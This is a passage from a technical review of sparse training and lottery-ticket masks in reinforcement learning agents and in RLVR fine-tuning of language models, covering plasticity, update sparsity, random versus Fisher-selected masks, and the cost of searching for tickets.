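Jin and colleagues argue that fixed masks are particularly fragile in reinforcement learning, because the mask is chosen when the agent has seen only data from its early, unskilled behavior, and learning from later data may require connections that were pruned. Their remedy, topology-aware revival, restores a few of the pruned connections once, right after pruning, and then fixes the mask.

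In each layer, the method restores either 1% of the deleted weights or enough connections to reach a minimum of (N ln N)/2, whichever is more, where N is the number of inputs plus the number of units. In random graph theory, this minimum is roughly the number of links needed before isolated points become rare. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 units, it is about 1,600 of 65,536 possible connections. The method chooses at random which connections to restore.

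The table gives average final scores on Humanoid over five seeds, with 256 units per layer:

| How the mask was made | TD3, 70% sparse | With revival | SAC, 80% sparse | With revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask (dense) | 6,597 | | 7,445 | |
| Keep the largest weights | 6,400 | 6,937 | 6,913 | 7,800 |
| ERK shares | 6,395 | 6,812 | 6,880 | 7,296 |
| SynFlow | 343 | 6,334 | 6,659 | 7,377 |
| SET (mask changes) | 5,866 | | 7,074 | |
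| RigL (mask changes) | 5,941 | | 5,644 | |

SynFlow scores each weight by how much signal can flow through it, without using any training data. With TD3, its mask made the agent perform very badly, and revival fixed this. Lowering SynFlow's sparsity from 70% to 69% adds about as many connections as the 1% rule restores, but it raised the score only to 355, so the placement of the connections mattered far more than their number.

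This supports the method better than it supports the argument about changing data. Neither SynFlow nor the ERK rule uses data, so their masks can't be fitted to the data an agent sees early in training. The restored connections are in place from the start, and nothing in the experiment shows that they become useful only later. SynFlow more likely failed because it left some layer with almost no connections, which would hurt an agent at any stage.

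Jin and colleagues' scores also disagree with those of Graesser and colleagues on one point. With TD3, both dynamic methods did worse than the better static masks, and on HalfCheetah the gap was in the same direction. Jin and colleagues ran three to five seeds per task, while Graesser and colleagues ran at least ten and tuned each method separately on these robots. Dynamic training has more settings to get wrong. *RNM-TD3* (2026), which uses a regular sparse pattern that suits hardware, found that agents did best when the mask changed only about every 5,000 environment steps, whereas image classifiers trained this way typically update the mask at every step.

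*On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davelouis, Martin and Bowling, 2025) tested whether the best mask for image inputs connects each hidden unit to a patch of neighboring pixels, as a convolutional layer does. Its DQN agents played MinAtar's Breakout and Space Invaders using a single hidden layer and masks that were 91% sparse, so each unit in Breakout received 36 of the 400 inputs. The study compared local patches, random connections, and connections chosen because one input helps predict another over time, and averaged 30 trials.

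One experiment froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights and trained only the output layer. On Space Invaders, local patches did best and even beat a dense hidden layer with about ten times as many weights. On Breakout, local patches did worst by a wide margin, while random connections came close to the dense network. When the hidden weights were trained too, the patches were still worst on Breakout, but the other masks did not all benefit equally, so the best mask depended on whether the hidden weights could change. No single pattern was best even across two games of the same type. This fits the earlier evidence that a ticket's mask partly encodes which inputs a task requires, and it limits what any general rule for drawing masks can achieve.

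### Plasticity as an explanation

The most common explanation for why removing connections improves an agent is that large dense agents lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning as their data change, and that sparsity protects it. Ma and colleagues used several measurements to look for signs of lost plasticity in the 109-million-weight networks.

Effective rank measures how varied a network's internal features are. The researchers feed the critic a set of situations, collect the features it calculates for each, and count the singular values of the resulting matrix that exceed a threshold. This count is the number of independent features the critic uses, which could not exceed 256 in this test. A critic that calculates nearly the same features for very different situations has a low rank.

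A dormant unit hardly responds to any input, which is measured by dividing its average activation by the average for its layer and checking whether the result falls below a small threshold. The researchers also tracked gradient size, since a network whose gradients shrink to almost nothing has nearly stopped learning.

Gradient interference concerns pairs of training examples. For examples i and j with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, the researchers calculate

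C(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|)

which runs from −1 to 1. Near −1, learning from one example undoes what the network learned from the other. Near 1, the two push the weights in the same direction, and near 0 the network can learn from each separately.

Finally, they tested resets, which replace a network's trained weights with new random ones partway through training and are known to restore plasticity. If plasticity loss holds an agent back, resets should help it.

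| Measurement | Large dense network | Large sparse network |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the critic | Lower than in the small dense network | Rises with sparsity, towards the maximum of 256 |
| Dormant units in the critic | Increase during training | Stay about as rare as in a small dense network, or rarer |
| Gradient size | Collapses late in training | Stays strong |
| Gradient interference | Strong by the end of training | Much weaker |
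| Effect of resets | Large improvement | None, or slight harm |

Obando-Ceron and colleagues found much the same in four Atari games. Pruned agents had fewer dormant units, a higher effective rank, smaller weights, less variable value estimates and less correlated gradients.

Most of these measurements only show that sparsity is correlated with healthy-looking networks. Good play may itself cause some of that health, since an agent that plays well reaches more varied situations, which may keep more of its units active. The reset test is stronger evidence because it changes plasticity directly. It shows that plasticity loss was limiting the large dense agents but not the sparse ones, though sparsity may also have other effects.

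Three findings suggest that lost plasticity isn't the whole problem. If it were, restoring plasticity should make a dense agent perform as well as a pruned one. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested periodic resets, restarts of only the dormant units, and two penalties that keep weights small, all on DQN. Pruning beat all four methods at every width, and most of the four did worse as the network grew.

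Sparsity also has an effect before training begins. Ma and colleagues scored how strongly an untrained network favors simple functions. SimBa's design had raised the score from 5.8 to 6.3, and a random mask added another 0.3 to 0.4. Larger scores went with larger gains from sparsity. An untrained network can't have lost any plasticity, so the effect looks more like ordinary regularization, which steers a network towards simple solutions.

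Pruning can help even when an agent's experience never changes. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sample of 5% of the play recorded from an earlier DQN agent, and gradual pruning still brought significant gains, mainly in wide networks. The training target still shifts in this setting. Evidence from different parts of the agent also points to the target. Ma and colleagues found that plasticity deteriorated in large dense critics but hardly at all in actors, and in the follow-up, critics benefited most from changing masks. The critic is the part trained on its own estimates, so moving targets are a better candidate for the cause than changing data in general.

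Even the count of idle units is ambiguous. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agents with frozen random convolutional layers used only some of the 64 units in their first trained layer, and in simple games very few:

| Game | Active units, frozen convolutional layers | Active units, trained convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1–3 | 58–64 |
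| Pong, with randomly repeated actions | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Breakout | 19–26 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |

Switching off the idle units in Pong barely changed the score, so the agents were playing with only the few that remained. The number of active units did not grow with the layer's width, which suggests that it depends on the game and the random features available. By the usual measure, more than 90% of the layer was dormant in ordinary Pong, yet agents with 7 and 11 active units played the harder version at expert level. Dormant units may therefore be lost capacity in some agents and capacity the task never needed in others.

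In three Pong agents, the set of active units settled within 15 to 30 million steps, and the score turned positive only 35 to 105 million steps after that. The agents then kept improving with the same few units for more than a billion steps. A structure that forms early can evidently support learning for a whole training run, but it can also limit the agent. The agent that settled on five units stopped at a score of about 14 out of 21, while those with seven and eleven reached more than 18. Three agents are too few to establish a rule. The study also concerns inactive units in otherwise dense layers, with no weights removed, so it does not show that a network built with only seven units from the start would learn as well.

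## Reinforcement learning on a small share of a language model's weights

The game-playing agents learned from random weights, but a language model usually starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, when its weights already hold most of the skill it needs. Researchers working with language models mostly study sparse updates, in which training changes a few weights and the model keeps using the rest as they were.

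In RLVR, GRPO compares each answer with the others that the model wrote to the same prompt, often 8 or 16 of them. An answer with reward Rᵢ, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO also limits each step. It takes the ratio of the text's new probability to its old one, and moving that ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 doesn't improve the objective any further.

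### How few weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues got their figure of 5% to 30% by comparing published models before and after reinforcement learning, across seven algorithms. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

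They then repeated two training runs and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. One restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 69.8% for full training. The two finished models had identical values for 90.5% of their weights, and all their weights matched to within 10⁻⁴. The looser match is weak evidence that the models are similar, because at a typical learning rate of about 10⁻⁶ a weight would need some 100 steps in the same direction to move that far. This procedure can't save any training, because it takes a complete training run to identify which weights to freeze.

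Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training text. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote itself, to which it already assigns high probability, so it needs little adjustment. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the text was unfamiliar to the model. An explicit penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without).

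### Rounding and small steps

Other researchers attribute part of the effect to how computers store the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that this treats 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although one is twice the other. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical, and found 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights, but in several models it changed more than half of them.

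Most training software runs the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring values lie 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Rounding therefore erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measures this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each GRPO step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same.

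Each step changes few weights because the steps are small. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 3 × 10⁻⁶ in these runs, whether the gradient is large or small. One such step usually can't change the rounded value of a weight larger than 256 × 3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.0008, and most of the weights are at least ten times that size. The software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up until they cross a rounding boundary. A whole run therefore changes far more weights than a single step does, which fits the finding in *Sparsity Curse* (2026) that update sparsity falls as training continues.

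When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable. So at the learning rates that keep reinforcement learning stable, rounding hides most of the weight changes.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the changes land in similar places each time. They compared five training runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights had a Jaccard similarity (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) of about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance. When they rearranged the weights inside two layers of another model without changing its output, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level. They argue that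 each step has to stay close to the current policy, that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the change away from each matrix's dominant directions, and that rounding hides the smallest movements.

*Sparsity Curse* reports that different reinforcement learning runs don't converge on shared directions. Both findings can be true, because two runs may change the same weights in different ways.

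The share of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how many weights the model needs for learning. Freezing most of the weights in advance is a more direct test.

### Training a random 1%

Adewuyi and colleagues drew a random mask for each weight matrix before training and kept it fixed. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models. The first, with 1.5 billion weights, trained on competition mathematics. The second, with 0.5 billion, trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The third, an instruction-tuned version of the second, trained on Alphabet Sort, in which the model sorts a growing list of names over two turns. Training lasted 100 steps for the first two models and 150 for the third.

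Nearly all of the 20 masks that left 1% of the weights trainable did as well as full training or better. On every task, training only the first or last layer did worse than using a random mask.

The masks had almost nothing in common. If each mask keeps a share p of d weights at random, two masks share p²d weights on average, and together they cover (2p − p²)d. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore about

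J = p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p)

which for p = 0.01 is 0.01/1.99, or 0.00503. The measured average for the larger model was 0.005031. This low overlap follows from drawing masks at random, so it is not a result in itself. The surprising part is that such different masks all worked, which led Adewuyi and colleagues to propose the multiple ticket hypothesis. It holds that a pretrained model contains very many small sets of weights that are each enough for RLVR, so that almost any random draw finds one.

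One passage in the paper gives the result as 20 successes out of 20. If that count is right, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of random masks of this size work (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

They also reduced the share of trained weights, with five masks at each level:

| Share trained | Weights trained, 0.5B model | Learning rate | Weights trained, 1.5B model | Learning rate | Compared with full training |
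|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 490 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 billion | 10⁻⁶ | |
| 1% | 4.9 million | 10⁻⁴ | 15 million | 10⁻⁴ | Similar |
| 0.5% | 2.4 million | 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 million | 10⁻⁴ | Similar |
| 0.1% | 490,000 | 10⁻³ | 1.5 million | 10⁻³ | Similar |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 10⁻³ | 770,000 | 10⁻³ | Similar |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 10⁻³ | 150,000 | 4 × 10⁻³ | Much worse |
| 0.001% | 4,000 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 15,000 | 10⁻² | Collapse |

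"Similar" includes results slightly above and slightly below those of full training. So training a random 0.05% of the weights roughly meets the accuracy part of the strict test on these tasks, although these subsets are tickets only in the sense that the update is sparse.

Adewuyi and colleagues also saw "a lot more model collapse" in masked training than in full training. They attribute the wide spread of scores at high sparsity to these collapses, but don't report how often they happened. They tuned the learning rate separately for each sparsity level and reported the result from the best one, which favors settings with erratic results, here the sparsest. Every run used the same training seed, so the spread reflects only the choice of mask.

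### The same test at one learning rate

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, got a very different result with random masks. Two of them had also worked on the study that reported the 5% to 30% figure. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,000 steps, with four training seeds and two random masks at each size. They also made masks from the weights to which the model's answers are most sensitive. For weight θᵢ, the measure of sensitivity is

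Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

over answers y that the model itself writes to prompts x, where π(y|x) is the probability of the answer. This is the weight's diagonal Fisher information. Zhang and colleagues prove that a weight's expected gradient can't exceed √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on how much the rewards vary. A weight with little effect on the answers therefore gets a small gradient whatever the reward is.

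The untrained model solved 22.7% of the MATH-500 problems, and full training raised this to 56.4%. The masks gave:

| Share trained | Most sensitive weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% |
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% |
| 0.5% | 54.0% | 26.4% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

Training a random 1% of the weights produced only a quarter of the gain from full training, while training the most sensitive 0.1% produced 85% of it. Choosing the sensitive weights took 800 extra answers, compared with 32,000 for the training itself. About three-quarters of the weights that were most sensitive at the start were still among the most sensitive later in training, which helps explain why a fixed mask kept working.

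The studies probably disagree about random masks because they used different learning rates. Zhang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ in every run, while Adewuyi and colleagues raised theirs a hundredfold for 1% masks. Adam moves every trained weight about equally far, so training 1% of the weights changes the model's output roughly a hundredth as much unless each weight moves a hundred times as far. The learning rates in Adewuyi's table follow this rule closely down to 0.05% of the weights. A mask of sensitive weights needs a much smaller increase in learning rate, because those weights have most of the effect anyway. The increase each mask needs would be different with SGD, a simpler algorithm that takes larger steps where the gradient is larger. Zhang and colleagues cite *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), which uses SGD for reinforcement learning, as evidence that the choice of algorithm strongly affects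 update sparsity.

Zhu and colleagues trained only a random 74% of the weights in a 1.5-billion-weight model and, as far as their settings show, left the learning rate unchanged. After 320 steps, the model averaged 55.3% on four mathematics tests, compared with 57.4% for full training.

Adewuyi and colleagues concluded that performance depends mainly on how many weights are trainable, and little on which ones. That is clearly false at a fixed learning rate. It may be true when the learning rate is tuned for each mask, but nobody has compared random and sensitive masks that way.

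### Why a random subset might be enough

The theory behind the multiple ticket hypothesis has three premises.

1. **Each step changes the policy only a little.** The KL divergence, a measure of how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, stays below a small limit K. For a small change Δ in the weights it is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher matrix, which also records how pairs of weights act together.
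2. **Few directions matter.** A direction is a particular combination of changes to all the weights. The r most influential directions account for nearly all of F, and r is tiny compared with the number of weights d.
3. **Each of those directions is spread over many weights.** No single entry of a direction is larger than μ/√d, for some moderate constant μ.

If all three hold, a random subset of k weights contains a piece of every important direction. If k is also larger than r, training can combine those pieces to approximate any useful step. Many subsets work, just as there are many ways to meet 44 targets by adjusting millions of knobs.

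The assumption that each step is small is plausible at ordinary learning rates, since GRPO's limit on probability ratios restrains each step, and Zhu and colleagues derive a bound of this kind. It is harder to defend for the sparsest masks, because at a learning rate of 10⁻³, Adam can change a weight of 0.01 by a tenth of its size in one step. Steps that are too large for so few weights may partly explain why performance drops when only 0.01% of weights are trained, and could also explain the more frequent collapses.

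Adewuyi and colleagues measured the number of directions as r ≈ 44 in the 0.5-billion-weight model on Alphabet Sort. They saved the gradient at each of 150 training steps and calculated how many independent directions those gradients mostly covered. But 150 gradients can't span more than 150 directions, however many the model has. Each gradient was also a reward-weighted average over a whole batch, so the calculation describes the path of one training run more than it describes F.

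Better evidence that few directions matter comes from a larger model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO while adjusting as few as 13 numbers. Each number controls a fixed pattern of change built from the dominant directions of the model's weight matrices, so changing it alters every weight in those matrices. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

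| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training. The comparison is imperfect because Morris and colleagues picked the best of seven learning rates for each size and took the scores for full training from another paper. Their headline result, a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, is also hard to reconcile with their own table, where the untrained model already scores 88.2%. The result still strongly supports the second premise. It also seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning avoids the dominant directions, since these small updates could only use those directions.

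The 13 numbers are not a random subset of the weights, so they don't support the premise that the directions are spread evenly. Adewuyi and colleagues did not test this premise either, and Zhang and colleagues' data on a model of similar size count against it. Before training, the average sensitivity, in units of 10⁻⁶, was 22.19 over all the weights and 4.48 over the least sensitive 99.95%. The other 0.05% of the weights therefore held (22.19 − 0.9995 × 4.48)/22.19, or about 80%, of the total sensitivity, and their average sensitivity was about 1,600 times that of the whole model. Under the third premise, no weight can be more than μ² times as sensitive as the average, so μ² must be at least about 1,600.

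The theory also fails to predict where random masks stop working. Just 45 weights satisfy the condition that k must be larger than r. A stricter version in the proof, in which k grows in proportion to r × log r, requires about 170. Yet training failed with 49,000 weights, roughly 1,100 times the measured rank. Adewuyi and colleagues nevertheless present the low rank as an explanation of the threshold.

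Their technical lemma gives a different answer again. It bounds the error of a random subset by

C μ² r √(ln(1/δ)/k)

where C is an unspecified constant and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky draw. With r = 44, δ = 5% and Cμ² = 1, bringing the error down to 0.5 takes about 23,000 weights, which is not far from the observed threshold. But the required number grows with the square of Cμ². If C is 1 and μ² is 1,600, it rises to about 59 billion, more weights than the model has. A bound that can ask for 23,000 weights or 59 billion doesn't explain why training fails at 49,000.

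The threshold is known only roughly. The smaller model succeeded with 247,000 trainable weights and failed with 49,000, while the larger one succeeded with 770,000 and failed with 150,000. Both results would fit either a fixed number of around 200,000 weights or a fixed share of around 0.02%. For a model with 70 billion weights, the fixed number would still be around 200,000, but the fixed share would mean 14 million. The largest language model tested with random masks under reinforcement learning appears to be Zhang and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight model. Adewuyi and colleagues expect larger models to have more working masks, but they warn that harder and longer tasks may need more trainable weights. They also suspect, but did not test, that random masks cause more forgetting of old skills than full training does, because the masks can change weights that reinforcement learning normally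 leaves alone.

### What a sparse update saves

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. At 32 bits per average, these take about 11,400 MiB of memory for 1.5 billion weights. When Adewuyi and colleagues trained 0.5% of the weights, the optimizer needed 118 MiB.

Sparse updates also reduce the data sent between computers during training. In large systems, some computers update the model while others use it to write answers, and the second group needs the new weights after each update. Miahi and Belilovsky report that Prime Intellect, which trained a 32-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections, needed 14 minutes on average to send them. Their own method sends only the weights whose rounded values have changed. For a 7-billion-weight model, this cuts each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the receiving computers end up with exactly the same weights as after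 a full transfer. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold reduction.

This saving needs no mask, because ordinary full training already leaves about 99% of the rounded values unchanged at each step. With a fixed 1% mask, the system would have to send up to 70 million two-byte values, which is also 140 MB.

The model still uses all its weights to write every answer and to process it again during training. Adewuyi and colleagues expect masks to shrink the memory needed for gradients as well, but their program calculates the gradient for every weight and then sets 99% of the results to zero. Zhang and colleagues did the same and state that their experiments don't establish any saving in memory or running time. A specialized program could calculate only the gradient entries it needs, though with a random mask it would still have to carry the error signal back through every layer.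 The masked models also trained for as many steps as the models with all their weights trained, so they had to write just as many answers.

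## The cost of finding a ticket

Iterative magnitude pruning requires many training runs to find a ticket that might make later training more efficient. Training an agent takes both environment steps and arithmetic, and pruning reduces only the arithmetic.

### What a search costs

Suppose a full training run takes N environment steps, and each of K rounds trains the agent and then removes 20% of the remaining weights. In every round, the agent restarts from its early weights and collects new experience, so the search takes K × N steps no matter how sparse the network becomes.

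The arithmetic shrinks from round to round if the hardware can skip the removed weights. The first round costs one dense run, the second 0.8 of one and the third 0.64. If one unit is the arithmetic of a dense agent's training step, the search costs

N(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^(K−1)) = N(1 − 0.8^K)/0.2

Most research software only simulates the mask by multiplying the removed weights by zero, and then the arithmetic is K × N as well.

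| Rounds | Weights left | Environment steps | Arithmetic, zeros skipped | Arithmetic, mask simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 5N | 3.4N | 5N |
| 10 | 10.7% | 10N | 4.5N | 10N |
| 20 | 1.2% | 20N | 4.9N | 20N |

Training the ticket after ten rounds adds about 0.1N of arithmetic, and another N steps if the ticket learns no faster than the dense agent. The total arithmetic can never exceed 5N, because the later rounds train tiny networks, but the number of steps grows with every round.

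Whether that matters depends on how long a step takes. A common run on simulated robots takes a million steps, so ten rounds take ten million. A physical robot that acts 20 times a second would need about 14 hours for one run and almost six days for the search. In a fast simulator, the same search is practical. Lange and Sprekeler trained PPO for 40 million to 1.2 billion steps per run, so a search of 20 runs at those settings takes 0.8 to 24 billion steps. Even so, they report that a whole search on their simulated robots took about ten hours on a single GPU.

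Arora and Teuscher needed 3,058 epochs (passes through the training data) to find and train a ResNet-20 ticket with 1.44% of the weights, which takes 19 rounds of pruning. The formula gives 3,057.5 epochs, from one full run of 160 epochs and 19 runs from epoch 7.5 to epoch 160. This is about 19 times the training of one dense network.

Removing more weights per round makes the search shorter. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Arora and Teuscher removed 53.58% of the remaining weights each round and reached 90% sparsity in three rounds. At that rate an agent's search would take 3N training steps and, with zeros skipped, the arithmetic of 1.7N dense steps. Debes found that 5 or 10 larger pruning steps kept much of the ticket's advantage on several tasks, but the performance of Yu and colleagues' LSTM tickets collapsed when they pruned in one step, so this saving has a limit.

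An off-policy agent could also train the networks in later rounds on environment steps stored during the first round. Those networks would then learn from fixed data without exploring, which is a different problem from the one the ticket is meant to solve.

### When a reused ticket pays off

A ticket can't save data on the task it came from, because the search already includes a full run on that task. It has to serve other tasks. Suppose it needs a share f of the usual steps on each new task. Over T tasks, the search and the tickets' runs together take KN + TfN steps, while dense agents take TN. The ticket pays off when

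T > K/(1 − f)

With K = 10 and f = 0.5, the search saves steps overall only if the experimenter uses the ticket on more than 20 tasks. If the ticket saves only a tenth of the steps on each task, that rises to more than 100 tasks, and if it saves none, the search never recovers the steps it used. Debes's sparser agents tended to take longer to reach the target reward, which would put f above 1. An experimenter who needed a trained agent for the first task anyway can subtract one round, which lowers the 20 tasks to 18.

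Arithmetic is easier to recover. A ticket with 0.8^K of the weights saves a share 1 − 0.8^K of a dense run's arithmetic on every new task, even if it takes just as many steps. Dividing the search cost by this saving gives

[(1 − 0.8^K)/0.2] / (1 − 0.8^K) = 5

so the search pays for itself after more than five tasks, whatever the number of rounds. This holds only on hardware that skips the zeros. With a simulated mask, the ticket's run costs as much per step as a dense one.

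### Moving a ticket to another task

Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019), in *One ticket to win them all*, tested the reuse of tickets in image classifiers. They used two networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and six datasets ranging from small grey pictures of clothing to ImageNet. They found tickets on one dataset with up to 30 rounds of pruning, gave each ticket a new output layer to fit another dataset's classes, and trained it on that dataset. They ran every condition six times.

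Tickets from the two largest datasets, ImageNet and Places365, did almost as well on every dataset as tickets found on that dataset. Tickets from small datasets transferred less well. The number of classes also seemed to matter, because CIFAR-100 tickets transferred better than CIFAR-10 tickets although both datasets have 50,000 training images. VGG19 tickets also mostly transferred to a different training algorithm. Those found with SGD and trained with Adam did worse than random tickets at low sparsity but significantly better at high sparsity.

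Morcos and colleagues compared their tickets mainly with random tickets, which is the weak test, and they acknowledge a small gap between transferred tickets and native ones. They also rewound the ImageNet tickets to their weights at the end of the third epoch. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so those weights had already been trained on as many images as in about 77 passes through CIFAR-10. Some of what transferred may therefore have been ordinary knowledge of images.

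The best source datasets also take the most compute to search on. If a run on the source task takes s times as much compute as a run on the new task, the break-even number of tasks rises to sK/(1 − f).

For agents, the most direct evidence on ticket transfer comes from Lange and Sprekeler. They found tickets for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with a torso mass of 10 and trained them on an Ant with a torso mass of 15. The transferred tickets beat randomly pruned networks but, at high sparsity, did not beat tickets found on the heavier robot. Tickets transferred better between training methods on the same robot. Those found with one evolution strategy often did as well under another as tickets found with that other strategy. They also beat random pruning under PPO, but had no strong advantage at the sparsities where PPO's own tickets were better.

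These experiments compared final performance, with five runs each. They do not give a value for f, so nobody can calculate a break-even point from them. Two versions of one robot are also much more alike than 20 tasks would usually be.

A ticket found on one task probably won't work on every other task. Vischer and colleagues found that a fully connected agent's mask removes inputs that its task doesn't need. A CartPole ticket that has lost the cart's position would be useless in a version of the game that rewards the agent for stopping the cart at a marked spot. The new task must also have the same number of inputs and actions as the old one, or the experimenter has to replace the layers that no longer fit.

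### Finding the mask earlier

If the mask settles long before training ends, the experimenter can stop the search early. You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Drawing Early-Bird Tickets*, observed this in image classifiers. Their method draws a mask after every epoch without applying it and measures how much it differs from earlier masks:

h = (1/n) Σ |m₁ᵢ − m₂ᵢ|

The distance h is the share of the n weights on which two masks disagree. When h falls below a threshold such as 0.1, the method prunes the network and trains the ticket. According to Rice University's *Early Bird uses 10 times less energy to train deep neural networks* (2020), the method could reach the same or better accuracy with 10.7 times less energy.

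If the mask settles after a fraction e of a run, the search takes eN steps instead of KN, and the break-even number of tasks falls to e/(1 − f). The ticket can then save data even on its first task if f is below 1 − e. With e = 0.1, the ticket must learn that task in less than 90% of the usual steps to save data.

The 0.1 threshold is too loose at high sparsity. When a mask keeps 20% of the weights, a distance of 0.1 means that a quarter of the kept weights have been replaced. When it keeps less than 5%, even two masks with no weights in common are less than 0.1 apart, so the test always passes. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the number of weights both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps. It uses early masks to make models hard for outsiders to fine-tune well. The developer trains only the weights in the mask and keeps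 the mask secret. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) applies the original early-bird idea to image generators.

An agent's mask may settle later, because its data change as it learns. Dimofte tested this with DQN on CartPole and Acrobot in *On the existence of Early-Bird tickets in Reinforcement Learning*, another Groningen bachelor's thesis. A DQN agent first explores by taking many random actions, then relies increasingly on its own estimates. On CartPole, masks drawn during exploration resembled one another but differed from later ones. Masks changed little once the agent was using what it had learned.

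Dimofte pruned agents at twelve points in training, reset them to their original weights and retrained them, with ten repeats:

- On CartPole, masks drawn between roughly episodes 25 and 100 matched the full network in score and training time, even with 80% of the weights removed.
- On Acrobot, only masks that removed 20% did so. Agents with 80% removed never reached the target score.

Pruning the agent and continuing from its current weights usually took fewer further episodes than resetting it. Dimofte built an algorithm on this that waits for exploration to end, compares successive masks, prunes once and continues training. On CartPole it cut total training time with up to 60% of the weights removed, but on Acrobot it often took longer than training the full agent. This is a form of pruning during a single run and doesn't produce a lottery ticket, because the remaining weights keep their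 trained values instead of being reset.

Searching for a ticket in an image classifier can also take less training if it uses only some of the images, but this is hard to copy in reinforcement learning. In *Efficient Lottery Ticket Finding*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched with only 35% to 78% of the training images. They kept images that the network repeatedly learned and forgot, and images that the full and pruned networks classified differently. Together with early stopping, this cut the training iterations of the search by 64% to 93%, depending on the dataset. An agent has no finished dataset to choose from, and it can only select its most useful steps after taking them.

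### Choosing the mask without a full run

Pruning at initialization picks the mask before any training. SNIP estimates how much each weight affects the error by multiplying the weight by its gradient. GraSP tries to keep gradients flowing through the pruned network, and SynFlow tries to keep signals flowing. For ResNet-20 with 1.44% of the weights left, these methods took 160 or 161 epochs including training, about a nineteenth of what rewinding took, but they were at least ten percentage points less accurate.

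Arora and Teuscher blame the scores, which are computed for each weight separately even though weights work together. In a test on VGG-16, SNIP and GraSP masks often did worse than rewound tickets even on the quantities the two methods are designed to optimize.

Methods that choose a mask at the start of training have had mixed results in reinforcement learning. *RNM-TD3* cites a study in which SNIP and GraSP stayed competitive at about 95% sparsity when agents learned from recorded experience. Those agents have representative data from the start, whereas an agent that gathers its own data has seen only unskilled play when the mask is chosen. Jin and colleagues' TD3 agent, which gathered its own data, failed almost completely with SynFlow's mask.

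Arora and Teuscher's alternative, Concrete Ticket Search, looks for the whole mask at once. It trains the network briefly, freezes the weights and gives each weight j an adjustable probability αⱼ of staying. In each search step it draws a soft mask

sⱼ = σ((logit(αⱼ) + εⱼ)/τ)

where εⱼ is random noise, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, logit is the inverse of σ, and τ controls how close the values lie to 0 or 1. The soft mask changes smoothly with αⱼ, so gradients can show which probabilities to raise. The search favors masks under which the sparse network's outputs resemble the dense network's, while a penalty keeps the number of weights near its target. It then keeps the most probable weights and trains them.

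| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy, concrete search | Accuracy, rewinding | Time, concrete search | Time, rewinding |
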